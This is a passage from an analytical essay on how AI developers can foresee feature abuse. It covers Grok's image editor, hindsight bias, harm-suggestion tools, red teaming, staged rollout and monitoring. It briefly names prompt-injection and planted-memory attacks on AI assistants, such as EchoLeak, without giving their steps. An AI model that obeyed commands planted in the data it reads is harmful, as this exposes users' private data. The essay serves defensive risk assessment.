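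The danger of Grok's photo editing was also known in advance. In 2019, an app called DeepNude had caused an outcry by turning pictures of clothed women into nudes. Nothing public shows what xAI's staff discussed before they released the editor in December 2025, so it would be unfair to say that they knowingly accepted the abuse. By 8 January, however, X knew that people were abusing the editor. That day it restricted the function to paying users instead of switching it off, and it continued to offer it for about another week.

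Many developers appear to give misuse low priority. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers mention when they publish a model with the risks that researchers discuss and the incidents reported in the news. Malicious use made up 4% of the developers' mentions, 17% of the researchers' risks and more than 22% of the incidents. About 85% of the developers' risk sections had no real content, mostly because the developers had left the template unchanged.

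The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists prefer reporting scams to reporting dull malfunctions and a model's developer may not know what products others will build with it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also found that malicious use was a common cause of harm among the 499 reported incidents it examined, but warned that such a collection is unlikely to be representative.

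Developers can notice a danger without describing it usefully. In one entry, the developer of a text-to-video model listed as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which a hurried reader could mistake for a benefit. The entry names the ability but not who would use it, against whom, or how.

Incident records can't settle how a team should rank such risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared security practitioners' ranking of risks with one based on 6,639 incidents. Agreement was about 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero. The practitioners may have misjudged the risks, but 6,297 of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which are unlikely to record the abuse of a feature that works. A team that ranked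 risks by those counts would rank feature abuse lower.

### Judging with the answer in hand

Anyone who fills in the table of verdicts already knows what happened, and that knowledge can affect their judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff reports that people who were told how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than they otherwise would have, even when the report was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description were relevant. In the same way, Coca-Cola's bot was one embarrassing marketing story among many in 2015, but it now looks like an obvious warning about Tay because we know what happened to Tay.

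FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded and two failed. A later experiment, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias. Participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61% when they judged with hindsight and 50% when they judged as if they didn't know it. People who had started with hindsight lowered their estimates when asked to set the outcome aside. This gives some hope for a test that limits the team to what was known before the incident, although people may find it harder to set aside a famous scandal than an outcome they have just read about.

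*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, the reverse of the usual pattern. But their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. An engineer who sincerely remembers worrying about a feature may therefore be wrong, so a company that wants to know whether its reviews work should rely on dated notes.

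Hindsight probably affects some verdicts more than others. The "yes" for personas is fairly reliable because the companies' own rules named the abuse. The "partly" for planted recommendations is less reliable because a team that didn't already know to pair links with memory would have had dozens of other pairs to choose from.

### How many harmless features would fail?

A method that flagged everything would have caught all five incidents, and the misuse question comes close to flagging everything. A household assistant might set timers, convert units, report the weather, play music, translate, summarise pages, keep a shopping list, send reminders, read out a calendar and share links to chats. An imaginative team could think of a way to abuse eight of these ten functions, all except unit conversion and weather reports, which seem safe. For example, a timer or music can wake a housemate, and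 an item on a shopping list can reveal a pregnancy.

To help rank the eight, the team can ask whether each function affects someone who hasn't agreed to it, whether that person can notice and stop it, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The timer and the music move down the list because the housemate can hear them and switch them off. A public link to a private chat stays near the top. All five incidents would rank there too, because in each case someone other than the abuser had little chance to notice or prevent the harm.

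Even a good review produces many false alarms when serious abuse is rare. Suppose a company has 200 features and four of them will be seriously abused. A review that catches three of the four but also flags half of the 196 harmless ones will produce 101 warnings, about 3% of them correct. If the specific questions reduce the false alarms to 20, about 13% of the warnings will be correct. Engineers who see six or seven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all the warnings.

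How much this matters depends on how the company responds to a warning. Discussing each of the 23 remaining features for an hour would take about three working days, a small burden compared with what happened to X. Cancelling all 23 would deprive customers of 20 harmless features. A sensible review therefore leads first to a test or a small limit, and only rarely to removal.

### Software that suggests harms

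Some researchers have tried to make the search easier by having language models suggest harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. It lists the people an AI product could affect and the ways the product could fail, then writes a short scenario for each combination. Crowd workers and GPT-3 completed the scenarios with possible harms, producing 4,113 examples for five imaginary products, including a hiring tool and a disease test.

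The researchers judged only 7% of the examples to be nonsense or not harms. This is a weak test, because a harm can make sense without being likely. The remaining examples average 765 per product, and reviewing them at one minute each would take nearly 13 hours. The nine specialists they interviewed found harms they believed they would have missed, but some thought the system replaced the work of coming up with ideas with the work of reviewing them.

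The system was also a poor fit for feature abuse because its scenarios begin with an AI mistake, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. When early versions didn't specify how people would use the AI's predictions, crowd workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses of the AI. The researchers wanted consequences instead, so they changed the wording. The discarded answers might have been more useful to a team looking for abuse vectors.

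*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that showed people news about similar products and generated possible uses, misuses and harms while they wrote instructions for a model. In a trial with 42 people at Google, participants listed harms for an email summariser, then worked on a different product with the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide. They then listed harms for an article summariser without help. On this second list, people who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms on average, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The group with the written guide showed almost no change.

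Seven raters, four of whom had helped write the paper, judged the extra harms to be neither more likely nor more severe. The raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale like the one Lambros and Wilson used. If experts disagree this much about which harms are serious, a longer list won't help a team decide where to start. The tool did change how participants thought. Most had begun with technical failures, and afterwards more of them considered who would use the product and how someone might misuse it.

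In a more recent study, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, people who read generated stories about a product gave answers covering 17 types of harm, while 79% of the answers from people who read no stories concerned privacy or well-being. This suggests that the stories helped people think more broadly, but a broad list can still miss the harm that later occurs.

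*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that searches 2,034 past incidents and ranks them by relevance to a new product. A team might have used this approach to link Tay to Coca-Cola's bot. GPT-4o rated the system's choices above those of a simpler text search in 212 of 246 cases. But the system was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so the result partly shows that it learned to match them. One of the researchers compared 50 of the pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%.

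Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mostly with at least a year's experience in AI, draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks and revise it after using the system. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and people who spend up to two hours thinking about risk would probably prefer their second plan even without the system.

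None of these three systems has been shown to suggest harms that later occur, which is the most important test. The trial of the first used imaginary products, and the trial of the second measured only raters' opinions. Tang and colleagues applied a system built on data up to October 2024 to products from the following 20 months, but they measured whether the suggested incidents seemed relevant, not whether anything similar later happened with those products.

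A proper trial would use a tool to list possible harms for a few hundred products on their release dates, seal the lists, and compare them with complaints and incidents a year or two later. Old incidents are no substitute, because a language model may have been trained on reports of them. For example, training data that includes news from 2016 onwards probably covers Tay, so a model's warning about a chatbot that repeats slurs may only reproduce that coverage.

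Such a trial should also count false alarms. The closest measured comparison is *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tested models on security analysts' work. When sorting articles about threats, the models found most of the relevant ones but also accepted many irrelevant ones. A harm-suggestion tool that raised as many false alarms would be useful to a team with time to review its output, but a nuisance to everyone else. Many developers already have more guidance than they use. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of developers who aren't enthusiasts for responsible AI, notes that templates and frameworks are already abundant.

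### Attacking the product before release

In *red teaming*, testers attack a product before its release to find out what could go wrong. It starts with a working product and a hostile tester rather than a list of functions, but companies can combine it with any of the methods above.

The incidents provide mixed evidence about red teaming. Microsoft's stress tests missed Tay's echoing of users, but outsiders who attacked finished products found EchoLeak, the leak through Claude's memory and the route into Muse. Affordance analysis and abusability analysis tend to miss technical combinations like these, so skilled attackers add something to those methods. However, the outsiders found these problems after release, when real users' data was already at risk. Anthropic said that it had found the problem with Claude's memory internally, yet the attack still worked when Paul tried it, so red teaming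 helps only if the company also has time to fix what the testers find.

Testers' findings depend on their instructions. If they are told to get past a model's safeguards, they will look for requests that the model should refuse and doesn't. Many of the harmful edits on X required no trick to get past safeguards, and a tester who asked for a swimsuit in a consenting colleague's photo might have recorded a success for the image editor. If the same tester had been given the misuse case and had played a stranger replying to a woman's post, they would have reported a very different result. Abusability analysis is close to red teaming with this kind of brief, plus a second tester who tries to recover from the abuse.

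There seems to be no published trial in which separate teams used red teaming, misuse cases, affordance analysis and abusability analysis on the same unreleased product. Without one, nobody can say which method finds the most problems for a given amount of work. A company with little money should probably begin with misuse cases, because they require only a list of the product's functions and can prevent a bad design before anyone builds it. Its red team can then test the most serious cases. An assistant that reads emails from strangers needs testing by skilled attackers regardless of the results of the misuse cases.

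### Waiting for users to find it

Some people argue that companies should monitor products more closely after release, because people discover abuse by using them. One participant in the trial of *Farsight* said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it". Zhang and colleagues argue that developers can never remove every failure by testing an application built on a language model. They say companies should treat security failures as a normal condition of operation and monitor for them, as they already monitor their computers for intruders. Their position paper does not measure how well this monitoring works.

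This argument is strongest when an abuse takes unusual imagination. A small red team will seldom include someone who would think of it, but a million users probably will.

Monitoring also found the abuse that was hardest to predict from a list of functions. Microsoft discovered the planted recommendations by reviewing links in emails. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each document in the model's input came from and noting when text that should be plain data contains commands. A company with such records could investigate a suspected attack like EchoLeak, even if it hadn't foreseen the route.

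Abuse between people who know each other is harder to monitor because it may leave no unusual trace. A polite daily question looks the same whether it goes to a plumber or a former partner. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which listeners could take the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" as neutral or abusive, depending on the speaker's tone. It also reports that some models flag too little abuse and others too much, and that threats often change faster than detection systems. Reading more of each conversation would help, but it would reduce the privacy of all users, including people asking an assistant how to leave an abuser.

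Companies can instead rely on complaints, if victims know they have something to complain about. Drew Crecente learned of the chatbot based on his daughter only through an automatic alert. Users may never suspect that someone has planted a memory in their AI assistant. A complaints system must also be open to people without an account, and someone must have the authority to act on the complaints.

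Speed matters most when harm builds up quickly. Grok's account posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in the nine days before X first restricted it, and deleting a post doesn't delete its copies. Automated filters can act faster than people, but *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures in language model applications, concludes that moderation systems alone aren't enough. In more than 10% of the incidents it covers, the company shut down the whole system, as Microsoft did with Tay. A company that has planned how to disable one function can avoid turning off everything else.

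Releasing a feature in stages would combine some of the advantages of testing and monitoring. If X had first offered the editor to 1% of its users, and they had behaved like the rest, they would have produced about 18,000 sexualised images of women over the same nine days. Staff could have seen the problem within hours and stopped the rollout. But 18,000 images is still a lot, and the company could have used the misuse case to anticipate the abuse before anyone made the first one. Gradual release makes more sense for abuses that a team can't identify in advance. If the team can identify an abuse that victims can't prevent or undo, it should put the limit in place before anyone uses the feature.
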